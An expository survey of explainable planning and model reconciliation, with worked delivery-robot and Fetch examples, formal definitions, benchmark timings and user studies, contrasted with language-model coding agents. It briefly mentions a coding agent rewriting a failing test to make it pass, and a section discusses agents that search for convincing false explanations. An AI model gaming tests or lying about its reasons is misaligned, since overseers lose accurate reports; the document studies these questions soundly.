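# Explainable planning, model reconciliation and the explanation of language-model agents' actions

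## What a planning model is and what it means to explain a plan

Explainable planning is the study of how a system that computes plans, or sequences of actions that lead to a goal, can explain its actions to a person who asks about them. People usually ask why the system did one thing rather than another. For example, a hospital porter might ask a delivery robot why it took the long corridor rather than the shorter route across the courtyard. A programmer who wanted a failing test to pass might ask a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read, edit and run code) why it rewrote the test rather than the faulty function.

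The two questions sound alike but have to be answered from different sources. The robot's route follows from a written description of its world, which anyone can check. The coding agent's actions come from a neural network that continues a growing text. Researchers designed the main methods of explainable planning for agents like the robot, and it is an open question how many of them also work for language-model agents.

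Most research on explaining AI deals with single outputs of trained models, such as why a network labels a picture as a cat, rather than with planning models or plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, contrasts this large "data-driven" literature with a much smaller "goal-driven" one about agents that choose courses of action.

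### The planning model

A planning model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs, the starting state and the goal. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write it as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts, each either true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. A is the set of actions, I the starting state, G the goal, and C a function that gives every action a positive cost. Three sets of facts define an action a: its preconditions pre(a), which must hold before the agent can perform it, the facts adds(a) it makes true, and the facts dels(a) it makes false.

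Three actions are enough for the delivery robot:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load parcel | robot at depot, parcel at depot | parcel aboard | parcel at depot | 1 |
| Cross courtyard | robot at depot, gate open | robot at ward | robot at depot | 3 |
| Take corridor | robot at depot | robot at ward | robot at depot | 5 |

At the start, the robot and the parcel are at the depot, and the gate is open. The goal is "robot at ward, parcel aboard". The gate isn't mentioned because a goal only has to specify the facts that somebody cares about.

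The robot can perform an action a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the result is the state (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). Loading the parcel leads to {robot at depot, gate open, parcel aboard}, and crossing the courtyard from there leads to {robot at ward, gate open, parcel aboard}, which contains both goal facts. A sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal is a valid plan. Loading and then taking the corridor is also valid. Driving first and loading afterwards is not, because the robot has left the depot by then. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, so the courtyard plan costs 4 and the corridor plan costs 6. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, which here is the courtyard plan.

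If the gate is shut, "gate open" is no longer part of the starting state, so the precondition for crossing the courtyard isn't met. The corridor plan is then the only valid plan, and therefore the optimal one. The planning model contains a complete answer to the porter's question: crossing the courtyard requires an open gate, and the gate was shut.

That answer does not mention how the robot searched for its plan. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) trace this to the field's convention that planning models should contain "axioms, not advice", as the planning researcher Drew McDermott put it. The modeller writes down what can happen and leaves the search to a general-purpose planner. A person can then check a claim about the gate without knowing about search algorithms. Checking that a plan is optimal is harder, and few people could do it unaided for problems of realistic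 size.

### How a language-model agent acts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, usually a tool call, based on the text so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request. The language model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it produces a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message, which can take hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

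In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The first tool call prints that file, and its contents become part of the prompt for the next step.

Before a tool call, a language model may write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before its answer or action. It may also write a declared plan, which is a list of the steps it intends to take. Codex has a tool for recording such a plan, with fields for the steps and an optional explanation. The loop as Bolin describes it has no step that compares later tool calls with the plan, and agents do not always follow the plans they declare. The user may not see the whole chain of thought either. Codex passes the reasoning from one call to the next as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt.

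Much of a planning model is missing here. Bolin prints four tool definitions. Three give a name, a description and parameters, while the one for web search gives only a type and a setting for external web access. The shell tool's parameters include the command, the working directory and a time limit. None of the definitions lists preconditions, effects or costs, and the shell tool's single definition covers both listing a folder and deleting it. The prompt has no list of facts either. It gives parts of a starting state (the directory and the type of shell), and the agent discovers the rest by reading files. The goal appears only as the user's sentence. A planner can test whether a state satisfies its goal by comparing two sets, whereas a Codex turn ends when the language model produces a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not the file is good.

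So "valid" and "optimal" are undefined for this agent. The network may have learned something about its commands' effects, since it so often picks ones that work, but the loop provides no copy of that knowledge to check an explanation against.

The questions people ask about these agents also tend to span many steps. *From Features to Actions* (2026) lists typical examples: why an agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy, carried forward a mistaken belief about the state, or failed to recover from an error.

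### Contrastive questions and foils

Philosophers and psychologists studied what counts as an answer to a why-question long before computer scientists did. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology because, he argued, AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

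A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative that the person expected or has in mind. People often leave the foil unsaid. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or Michael opening the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

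The philosopher Peter Lipton, on whom Miller draws, argued that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones, because only the difference between the two cases matters. A full account of why the robot is in the corridor would include the parcel, the order from the ward, the layout of the building and every cost in the table. The gate is enough to explain why the robot is in the corridor rather than the courtyard, but it is irrelevant to why the robot did not stay at the depot, which the order from the ward is enough to explain.

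The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that a plain "why P?" can come from simple curiosity, without a foil, and that answering it requires the unbroken chain of causes. But they grant that contrastive questions are typical when something unexpected has happened. Most questions about agents arise this way, as when the porter asks about the robot because it surprised him.

The greater practical difficulty arises when the person asking doesn't state the foil. Reading every "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't solve this, because Lipton showed that answering the second question amounts to listing all the causes of P. Fox and colleagues point out that "why did you do that?" is ambiguous even when the planning model is fully explicit. In a long plan, the person may not see which later step the action serves, while in a short one the question is more likely to mean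 "I would have done B". Fox and colleagues dismiss the answer "because it got me closer to the goal" as obvious, and it would be equally true of many foils.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, formalize the exchange. The person asks "why plan π?" or "why not plan π′?", and may give the foil π′ in full, in part or not at all. "Why didn't you cross the courtyard?" gives a partial foil, which stands for every plan that includes crossing the courtyard. An explanation succeeds if it lets the person verify that the planner could not have produced the foil, or that the foil is no better than the actual plan.

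The selective and social sides of explanation both concern what to leave out. Miller found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, with some bias, and fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built these ideas into a program that schedules hospital nurses under rules with penalties. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of nurses missing, and the penalty for splitting a nurse's weekly days off is 3. When asked about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and cites the undesirable result. Its foil is only the absence of the assignment, the bare negation that Lipton warned about, but the penalties narrow down which consequences to mention.

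### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of an action. A plausible explanation is one that a person finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose it is raining on the day of the shut gate, and the porter asks a language model with access to the robot's log and the weather report why the robot took the corridor. The language model replies that the robot did so to keep the parcel dry. The porter is convinced, but the planning model contains no fact about rain, so the rain cannot have affected the plan. If the gate had been open, the robot would have crossed the courtyard despite the rain.

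Sreedharan and colleagues call the first property soundness and tie it to a test of this kind, in which the decision should change if the conditions named in the explanation do not hold. The danger in the example is real, since several research groups have had language models explain robots that run on behaviour trees, which are fixed branching structures of conditions and actions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes one approach that includes the tree and its current state in the prompt, but argues that even this does not guarantee that the explanation matches the tree's reasoning.

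An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Many planners choose each step by estimating the remaining distance to the goal. A list of those estimates would be true but mean nothing to the porter.

Researchers disagree about how far to trade one property for the other. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a person's trust or get them to act in some positive way, though he notes that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the person who wants to understand. Sreedharan and colleagues call trying to satisfy users a slippery slope and warn against training systems on whatever explanations please people. Their position seems safer when the person has to use the explanation to decide whether to let the agent continue.

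### Early explaining systems

Programs have explained themselves for decades. Expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written if-then rules, typically answered a why-question by displaying the rules they had applied. Planning researchers later produced similar explanations of plans, some of which laid out the causal and temporal links between the steps. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called this kind of explanation a soliloquy and objected that the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own planning model, on the assumption that this would help the listener. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's co-authors, counted his own 1990 work among the soliloquies. Such an explanation may well help an expert who is debugging the planner, but it does little for a porter who has never heard that the courtyard has a gate,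 because his picture of the robot's planning model (the user's model) lacks the precondition that the plan depends on. The paper proposed model reconciliation, which means correcting the parts of the user's model that make the plan look wrong.

### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Four questions apply to any system's explanation: what the person asked, what the answer drew on, how the system computed it, and what would show it to be false. All four have clear answers for the robot at the shut gate. The porter asked why it took the corridor rather than the courtyard. The robot's answer drew on one precondition and the starting state, and the robot computed it by comparing two sets. The answer would be false if someone opened the gate, changed nothing else, and the robot still took the corridor.

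Suppose the coding agent replies that it rewrote the test because the test expected an outdated date format. The programmer's question was as clear as the porter's, but the reply may or may not have drawn on anything in the text of the run. The language model produced it as it produces all its output, by continuing a prompt. The programmer can check whether the format is outdated, but that would only show that the reason is a good one. To find out whether it was the agent's reason, she would have to run the agent again on a copy of the project in which that format is current and see whether it leaves the test alone.

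## A robot that tucks its arm before driving: model reconciliation

A porter who has never heard of the gate is missing one fact from the robot's planning model, and he would struggle to pick it out if the robot recited the whole model. Model reconciliation is a way of computing which facts to pass on. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate it with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Somebody steering the robot for the first time would probably not guess this.

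The robot's task is to carry a block from one place to another. Its optimal plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, put down the block. The user expects three, because in the user's model the robot can drive with its arm out. Both planning models have the same starting state and goal. They differ in two actions:

| Action | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | requires the robot to be at the place it leaves, "hand tucked" and "crouched" | requires only that the robot be at the place it leaves |
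| Tuck | makes "hand tucked" and "crouched" true | makes "hand tucked" true |
| Crouch | makes "crouched" true | the same |

"Crouched" means that the robot's torso is down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so that the arm can rest on the base. The user's model therefore lacks two preconditions of moving (the arm is tucked and the robot is crouched) and one effect of tucking (the robot is crouched).

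In the user's model, the robot's plan would work, but the tuck is a wasted step. Chakraborti and colleagues explain the plan with a single correction to that model, which is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user adds this precondition, the three-step plan fails at the move. Every working plan must now include a tuck, so the shortest has four steps, and the robot's plan is optimal in the user's model too.

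The user still knows nothing about the torso. That doesn't matter if they only want to know why the robot tucked its arm, but they would need the other facts too if they were about to drive the robot by hand.

### The problem in formal terms

To let a program find such corrections, Chakraborti and colleagues write both planning models in PDDL, the field's standard notation for planning problems, and use a function Γ to break each model into a set of statements. Each statement has one of six forms: the starting state has fact f, the goal has fact f, action a has precondition f, action a makes f true, action a makes f false, or action a has cost c. If R is the robot's model and U is the user's, the difference between them is Γ(R) Δ Γ(U), the statements that belong to one set but not the other. For Fetch, this difference contains three statements.

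Each edit either adds exactly one statement that Γ(R) contains or removes exactly one that Γ(R) lacks. For example, if the porter wrongly believes that the gate is open, the program may remove "the starting state has gate open" from his model, because the robot's model has no such statement.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in planning model M, which counts as infinite if π is not valid there, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan π\* and the two models R and U, where the plan is optimal for the robot: C(π\*, R) = C\*(R). A solution is a set of edits that turns U into a new model U′ in which

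C(π\*, U′) = C\*(U′).

If every Fetch action costs 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3 before the explanation. Adding the tucked precondition raises the right side to 4.

The looser 2017 definition counted any set of edits as an explanation if it narrowed the gap between the two sides, and treated closing the gap as a desirable but optional property called completeness. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, made equality part of the definition. If an action existed in only one of the two models, they gave the other model a dummy copy whose preconditions can never hold. They also stressed that U is only the robot's estimate of what the user believes, since "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head".

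Equality matters even when the robot's plan is better than the one the user expected. Suppose the porter thinks the gate is shut and expects the corridor plan, which costs 6, while the robot crosses the courtyard at a cost of 4. Telling him that the gate is open shows that the robot's plan works. But if he also believes that a tunnel behind the gate leads to the ward at a cost of 1, he will now wonder why the robot didn't load the parcel and take the tunnel, for a total cost of 2. The explanation therefore also needs a second edit, to remove the tunnel from his model.

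### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the edits. They want an explanation to be complete, short, easy to compute and monotonic. An explanation is monotonic if no further true edit can stop the plan from being optimal in the user's model.

| Kind | Edits it contains | Always complete? | Always monotonic? | Edits for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | every difference in the actions of the plan | no | no | 3 |
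| Model patch | every difference | yes | yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | the fewest that make the plan optimal | yes | no | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | the fewest that make the plan optimal whatever the user learns later | yes | yes | 2 |

A plan patch is quick to compute but can leave out the answer to the user's question. The porter asks why the robot took the corridor, and the only error in his model concerns crossing the courtyard. That action isn't in the robot's plan, so the plan patch is empty. A model patch always contains the answer, along with corrections to everything else the user has wrong.

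The single edit about the tucked arm is the minimally complete explanation for Fetch. Although correct, it can fail when the user later learns another true fact. Suppose the user reads in the manual that the robot must be crouched before it moves. In the user's model, tucking doesn't lower the torso, so the user now expects a five-step plan with a tuck and a separate crouch. The robot's four-step plan looks as if it can't work, and the user is more confused than before the explanation.

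To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues offer two edits instead: tucking also makes the robot crouch, and moving requires it to be crouched. (In print the second edit names the move from location 2 back to location 1, apparently a slip that the later versions repeat.) If the user afterwards learns that the arm must be tucked as well, the four-step plan is still optimal. Listing all eight combinations of edits shows why, again at a cost of 1 per action:

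| Edits made to the user's model | Shortest plan | The robot's four-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 steps | valid but too long |
| tucked precondition | 4 | optimal |
| crouched precondition | 4 | invalid |
| crouched effect | 3 | valid but too long |
| tucked and crouched preconditions | 5 | invalid |
| tucked precondition, crouched effect | 4 | optimal |
| crouched precondition, crouched effect | 4 | optimal |
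| all three | 4 | optimal |

The table also contains a second monotonic pair, the tucked precondition with the crouched effect. There are often several minimal explanations, and the theory doesn't rank them. Here the second pair seems better. With the printed pair, a user could ask why the robot didn't crouch instead of tucking, since picking up, crouching, moving and putting down would also take four steps in the edited model. The tucked precondition rules out that plan, because crouching leaves the arm out.

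This is a small gap in the 2021 treatment of foils. When the user names a foil, Sreedharan and colleagues require the robot's plan to have a strictly lower cost than the foil in the edited model. They regard the open question "why this plan?" as the harder one, and an answer to it as covering every possible foil at once. A tie is an exception, because the printed pair makes the robot's plan optimal but doesn't make its cost lower than the crouching plan's. In their later book, they require only that the plan cost no more than the foil. That makes the definitions consistent, but the user who asked about crouching still has no reason for the tuck.

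A monotonic explanation is one that later facts can't overturn. Whether it is worth its extra length depends on whether the listener will learn more later. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and that pupils learn Newtonian physics before relativity. A patient who will see several doctors is better served by a monotonic explanation.

### Searching from either end

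The plan patch and model patch require only a comparison of two sets. The two minimal kinds of explanation require a search through the planning models that lie between the user's and the robot's, and each step involves solving a planning problem.

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the user's model and tries small sets of edits before larger ones. For Fetch, the program first solves the unedited user's model and finds a three-step plan, so the robot's plan needs explaining. It then generates the three models that are one edit away. If it tries the crouched precondition first, the robot's plan turns out to be invalid. With only the crouched effect, the three-step plan is still the shortest. With only the tucked precondition, the shortest plan has four steps, and the program stops and returns that edit. It has solved at most four of the eight models. Because it tries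 all single edits before any pair, the first explanation it finds is also the shortest.

When several candidates have the same number of edits, the program first tries those that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the best plan of the model under consideration. Changing any other action wouldn't affect the cost of either plan, so it couldn't by itself change how they compare. This ordering doesn't help with Fetch, where all three differences concern moving and tucking.

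The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and undoes corrections one at a time, looking for the largest set of facts that the user can safely go without. Either the tucked precondition or the crouched precondition can safely be left out on its own. Leaving out the crouched effect makes the robot's plan invalid, so the program records this omission as harmful and skips every combination that includes it. The only remaining combination leaves out both preconditions, and it fails because the three-step plan becomes possible again. The explanation therefore consists of the crouched effect and one of the two preconditions. The program has solved five of the eight models.

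The skipping rule separates the two kinds of explanation. The model that contains only the tucked precondition passes the optimality test, but it omits the crouched effect, so the second search never visits it.

In the worst case, either search has to go through all 2ⁿ combinations of the n differences. Sreedharan and colleagues note in the 2021 article that checking whether a given plan is valid takes time polynomial in its length. The main bottleneck is checking whether the plan is optimal, which generally means finding the cost of the best plan in each new model.

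Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also tried an approximation that replaces the optimality test with three tests that take less computation. First, the robot's plan must be valid in the edited model. Second, the plan must have a lower cost there than in the user's model, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. Third, every action must supply something that a later action or the goal needs, and nothing in between may undo it. The tucked precondition passes all three tests because the robot's plan works, the expected three-step plan doesn't, and the tuck supplies what the move requires. But the tests compare the robot's plan only with the one the user expected, so they could miss a third plan with a lower cost than both.

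### Sizes and running times

Chakraborti and colleagues measured all this in three standard test domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (delivering packages). They created each user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model, and solved four problems per domain. The figures below give the range over the four problems. The times for the minimally complete explanations were measured with the ordering rule switched on.

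| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model difference (edits) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan patch (edits) | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Minimally monotonic (edits) | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Minimally complete (edits) | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time, minimally monotonic (seconds) | 305.3–1,100.8 | 2,018.4–3,801.3 | 8.6–13.7 |
| Time, minimally complete (seconds) | 11.7–126.6 | 12.8–104.9 | 71.4–100.4 |

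In Rover, a user with ten errors needs to be told about only one or two of them. In Logistics, the plan depends on nearly everything the user has wrong, and on two of the four problems the shortest complete explanation includes every difference between the user's model and the planner's. The paper's rule of thumb is that a minimally complete explanation is shorter than a minimally monotonic one, which is much shorter than the full list of differences. This describes BlocksWorld well, but in Rover and Logistics the two minimal explanations are the same length on every problem. Plan patches contain almost every difference in Rover, although they are supposed to be concise.

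Logistics is also the only domain where the monotonic search was faster. On the two problems where all five corrections are necessary, the plan is no longer optimal if any one of them is undone, so the monotonic search, which starts from the robot's model, stops after six models. The search that starts from the user's model may have to try all 32.

The ordering rule cut the time on one BlocksWorld problem from 168.3 to 73.3 seconds, but made hardly any difference in the other two domains. The approximation was disappointing, producing explanations of the same size in about the same time in BlocksWorld and Rover. Its largest savings came on two Logistics problems, where it took 36.4 seconds instead of about 100 and returned three edits. The shortest complete explanations for those problems have five edits, so the approximate ones can't have been complete.

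In a second experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues varied the number of differences in BlocksWorld and timed the search for a minimally complete explanation:

| Differences | Possible models | Problem 1 (seconds) | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.0 | 109.4 | 15.4 | 110.2 |
| 7 | 128 | 7.3 | 600.1 | 23.3 | 606.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48.4 | 6,849.9 | 264.2 | 6,803.6 |

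The slowest search took almost two hours, far too long for a person waiting for an answer. The number of differences does not reliably predict the search time. Searches with ten differences took between 48 and 6,850 seconds here, but no more than 127 seconds in the first experiment, which used different random deletions. With its skipping rule, the monotonic search expanded only 128, 64, 32 and 32 of the 1,024 possible models on four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences.

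We can learn little from these experiments about how many errors real users have. The artificial users only lacked preconditions and effects, and never held false beliefs such as that a tunnel exists when it doesn't. Their errors were also scattered at random, whereas a person who has misunderstood one thing about a robot has probably misunderstood related things.

### Versions in logic and probability

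The same idea works for conclusions other than "this plan is optimal". *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the agent and the user each have a set of logical formulas. The agent's set implies some conclusion φ that the user's set does not. An explanation consists of formulas from the agent's set for the user to add and formulas from the user's own set to give up. After both changes, the user's set must imply φ.

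Their small example applies to the porter's case. Let a stand for "the gate is shut", b for "the robot takes the corridor" and c for "there is a notice on the gate". The robot's set contains a, "if a then b" and "if a then c". The porter's set contains "not a" and "if a then b". To explain b, the robot tells him a without mentioning the notice, and he drops "not a" because it contradicts a.

Vasileiou and colleagues contrast this with a monolithic explanation, which is the smallest part of the agent's own set that implies the conclusion, chosen without regard to what the listener believes. Here that would be "a" together with "if a then b". The porter already knows "if a then b", so the reconciling explanation leaves it out. It also includes the step of giving up "not a", which the monolithic explanation doesn't mention.

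The probabilistic version is for cases where the agent isn't sure what the user believes. Each formula in the user's set gets a weight, and the probability of a possible world w is

P(w) = (1/Z) · exp(sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in w),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total over all the worlds in which it is true. Suppose "not a" has weight 1 and "if a then b" has weight 2. Working through the four combinations of a and b gives a probability of 17% that the gate is shut and 57% that the robot takes the corridor. If the porter then accepts for certain that the gate is shut, the probability of the corridor rises to 88%.

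A good explanation in this setting raises the probability of the conclusion while conflicting as little as possible with what the user probably believes. Telling the porter that the gate is shut raises the probability a lot but conflicts strongly with his beliefs, since he was 83% sure that it was open. The strict version cannot express this trade-off. However, the explanation no longer guarantees the conclusion, and the porter in this example still has a 12% chance of expecting something else after hearing it.

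### When the robot's model is wrong

Vasileiou and colleagues list three assumptions behind most work on model reconciliation: the agent's model is correct, the agent has access to an approximation of the user's model, and both models are deterministic. They defend the first by saying that an agent explains from its own perspective. Sreedharan and colleagues are more cautious in the 2021 article, where they say that the robot's model need not be true, but the robot has nothing else to base its explanations on.

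Suppose the sensor on the courtyard gate is broken and reports an open gate as shut. The robot takes the corridor and tells the porter that the gate is shut. The explanation passes every formal test, and it is faithful because the reading did cause the robot to take the corridor. But it is false, and the edits can only move the porter's correct model of the gate towards the robot's incorrect one. The explanation may still be useful, since a porter who can see the open gate from the window now knows what to repair.

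The formal problem has no step in which the porter can object, but RADAR, a decision-support program that Sreedharan and colleagues describe in their book, lets its user do so. In their example, a commander is planning how to put out a fire in the city of Tempe, and RADAR suggests a plan with unexpected steps for alerting the fire chief. When the commander asks why, RADAR replies with two edits, which state that the chief must be alerted before big fire engines can be deployed and before rescuers can be deployed. The commander accepts the edit about rescuers and rejects the one about engines. RADAR then changes its own model and produces a new plan, which needs no further explanation when the commander asks for one.

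This repairs the assumption only if the user is right. A commander who wrongly rejects an edit will get a plan that matches the mistake, and RADAR will report no further difference. The veto makes sense for RADAR's intended users, who are experts with better knowledge of the domain than the program's model contains. Letting a newcomer to Fetch veto the tucked precondition would be dangerous.

### When the user cannot plan perfectly

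The test C(π\*, U′) = C\*(U′) compares the robot's plan with the best plan in the user's edited model. A user can confirm that the test holds only by finding that best plan, or at least by seeing that no other plan beats the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assume that the user plans as well as the planner does. This assumption is harmless when the plan has four steps and the edit adds one precondition. In a Logistics problem with many packages and vehicles, a user could accept every edit and still not know whether the robot's plan is the best one.

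The 2021 article suggests two ways to relax the assumption. One is to accept a plan whose cost is within a margin δ of the best, so the test becomes |C(π\*, U′) − C\*(U′)| < δ. This suits a user who doesn't notice small inefficiencies. If δ is 2, Fetch's extra step needs no explanation, since 4 − 3 is less than 2. The other way is to consider the user's K best plans instead of only the optimal one.

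Neither change helps a user who makes mistakes in the other direction. Somebody who overlooks a precondition while thinking through a plan may still believe that a foil works after hearing the fact that rules it out. Such a user needs to see the foil fail step by step, which a list of edits doesn't show. An explicit foil makes the task easier because the user has to compare only two plans. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their book that the user could raise further foils after each answer.

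They concede there that people are not perfectly rational planners, but reply that the explanations have still proved useful in studies with people. The optimality test is probably best seen as a test of whether the explanation contains enough information, not of whether a particular person can draw the conclusion from it.

### False edits

Only the rule that every edit must agree with the robot's model prevents false explanations, because a false explanation can also pass the optimality test. Suppose the porter asks why the robot took the corridor, and the true answer is that crossing the courtyard requires an open gate. The robot could say instead that parcels fall off on the way across. This edit tells the porter that crossing the courtyard makes "parcel aboard" false. The courtyard plan then no longer reaches the goal, so the corridor plan is optimal in the porter's model. The false explanation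 has one edit, just like the true one, and the porter can't tell them apart.

Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out at the end of the 2017 paper that, without the rule, a planner could produce explanations that it "knows are not true". They also noted how little anyone had written about how explanations, excuses and lies are related. The fullest discussion is in the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, which draws on two 2019 papers by Chakraborti and Kambhampati. The book uses the word "lie" only for information that the agent knows to be false, though it allows that a minimally complete explanation might count as a lie by omission, since it can rely on the user's remaining errors.

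The book gives two reasons, apart from dealing with an adversary, why someone might want an agent that lies. The agent could persuade a teammate to do something that benefits the team, or tell a white lie when the true explanation would take too long to give. The book cites medicine as a precedent for helpful lies, since people have argued that it can be useful for doctors to give patients placebos or withhold information from them.

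A program can lie by running the same search with the agreement rule switched off. If it invents no new facts or actions, the search space is still finite but much larger, and the book remarks that telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier. The delivery robot has five facts and three actions, which make 55 possible statements even without action costs, and so 2⁵⁵ possible models (about 36 quadrillion), compared with two in the honest search. But computational difficulty is a weak safeguard, because a program looking for a short lie has only 55 single edits to try, including the one about falling parcels.

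Finding a lie that people will believe is harder. The book suggests limiting the program to removing statements, choosing changes that resemble how real environments change over time, or using a language model to invent related facts and actions.

According to the book, the 2019 studies found that lay users were open to an agent deceiving them if this was guaranteed to benefit the team. But the book argues that an agent can rarely guarantee this, because its sensor may be faulty or it may have overlooked something, and that a person may well judge an agent that lied more harshly than one that made an honest mistake. The book sets aside the ethics of building such an agent.

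With the rule switched off, an agent's explanations, even the true ones, are no evidence about its planning model unless somebody checks them. For an agent like the delivery robot, anyone with access to that model can check easily. An engineer can look up the action for crossing the courtyard and see that it has no effect on the parcel. The porter would have to wait for a day when the gate is open and watch the robot arrive at the ward with its parcel still aboard.

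## A rescue robot with a newer map: model reconciliation tested with people

The BlocksWorld and Logistics tests used artificial users, which cannot misread an edit or become impatient. Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies to see how people handle these explanations, described in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper. Both are set in a building after a disaster, where a robot searches inside while a human commander directs it from outside. The commander has the floor plan from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some corridors and collapsed walls have opened new paths, but only the robot's map shows these changes.

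The robot's model R and the user's model U therefore contain the same actions and goal, and differ only in the starting state. A typical edit is "the way from P2 to P3 is clear". Chakraborti and colleagues chose this setting partly because anyone can read a map, whereas they thought a package-delivery problem would need expert participants.

### People as explainers

In the first study, participants played the robot. Each saw the true map, with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan worked and was the best one available. Everyone explained twelve plans. Twelve participants got no other instructions, and the other ten were told to use as little information as they thought necessary. All 22 were students who had answered an email to their department.

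The first group mostly gave model patches, which list every difference between the two maps. Most explanations from the second group were minimally complete. Very few people in either group gave a plan patch, which can leave out why a rival route fails. Chakraborti and colleagues had wrongly expected people to drop irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that listing everything took little effort because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time.

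The instructions asked participants for map corrections, which weakens the study as evidence for model reconciliation. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that participants were free to add other things, which many did. Afterwards, participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, although the summary table in the conference paper reports agreement on both.

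Some additions compared the plan's cost with that of other routes. Others gave reasons against only the routes the teammate would probably have expected. A few participants left out corrections the teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked can conclude that there is no rubble in it. An explanation given after the robot acts can therefore be shorter than one given beforehand, but the search for minimal explanations doesn't take this into account.

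### People as judges

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. The robot proposed a route on each of the same twelve maps, and the participant had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation first, which appeared as corrections to their map. The scoring was as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement about whether the route is optimal | −20 |
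| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Accepting a route that cannot work | −400 |
| Skipping the map | 0 |

All of the routes were in fact workable. The 400-point penalty was there to discourage guessing. Each participant received $10 for taking part and up to $10 more, depending on their score.

When the robot followed its own optimal plan, the program chose at random among a minimally complete explanation, a model patch and a variant of the plan patch that also dealt with one route the participant might expect. After a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the right answer was "optimal". On four or five of the maps (the preprint gives both numbers), the plan patch showed only that the route worked, so the right answer was "workable".

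Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", and that this held for plan patches too. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The participants' judgements are better evidence than their ratings, because people can like an explanation they have misunderstood.

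Even so, a participant who believed that the robot always chose the best route would have given the right answer after every complete explanation. The maps with incomplete plan patches are more informative, because that participant would have been wrong on those maps. The study also reports no comparison with people who judged the same routes without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

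In theory, a robot's route needs no explanation if it is already optimal on the participant's own map, but participants asked for one about a third of the time. When the route was worse than another on their map, they failed to ask about 40% of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed both results to people's limited ability to find the best route by eye, and the unnecessary requests also to the caution that the game encouraged.

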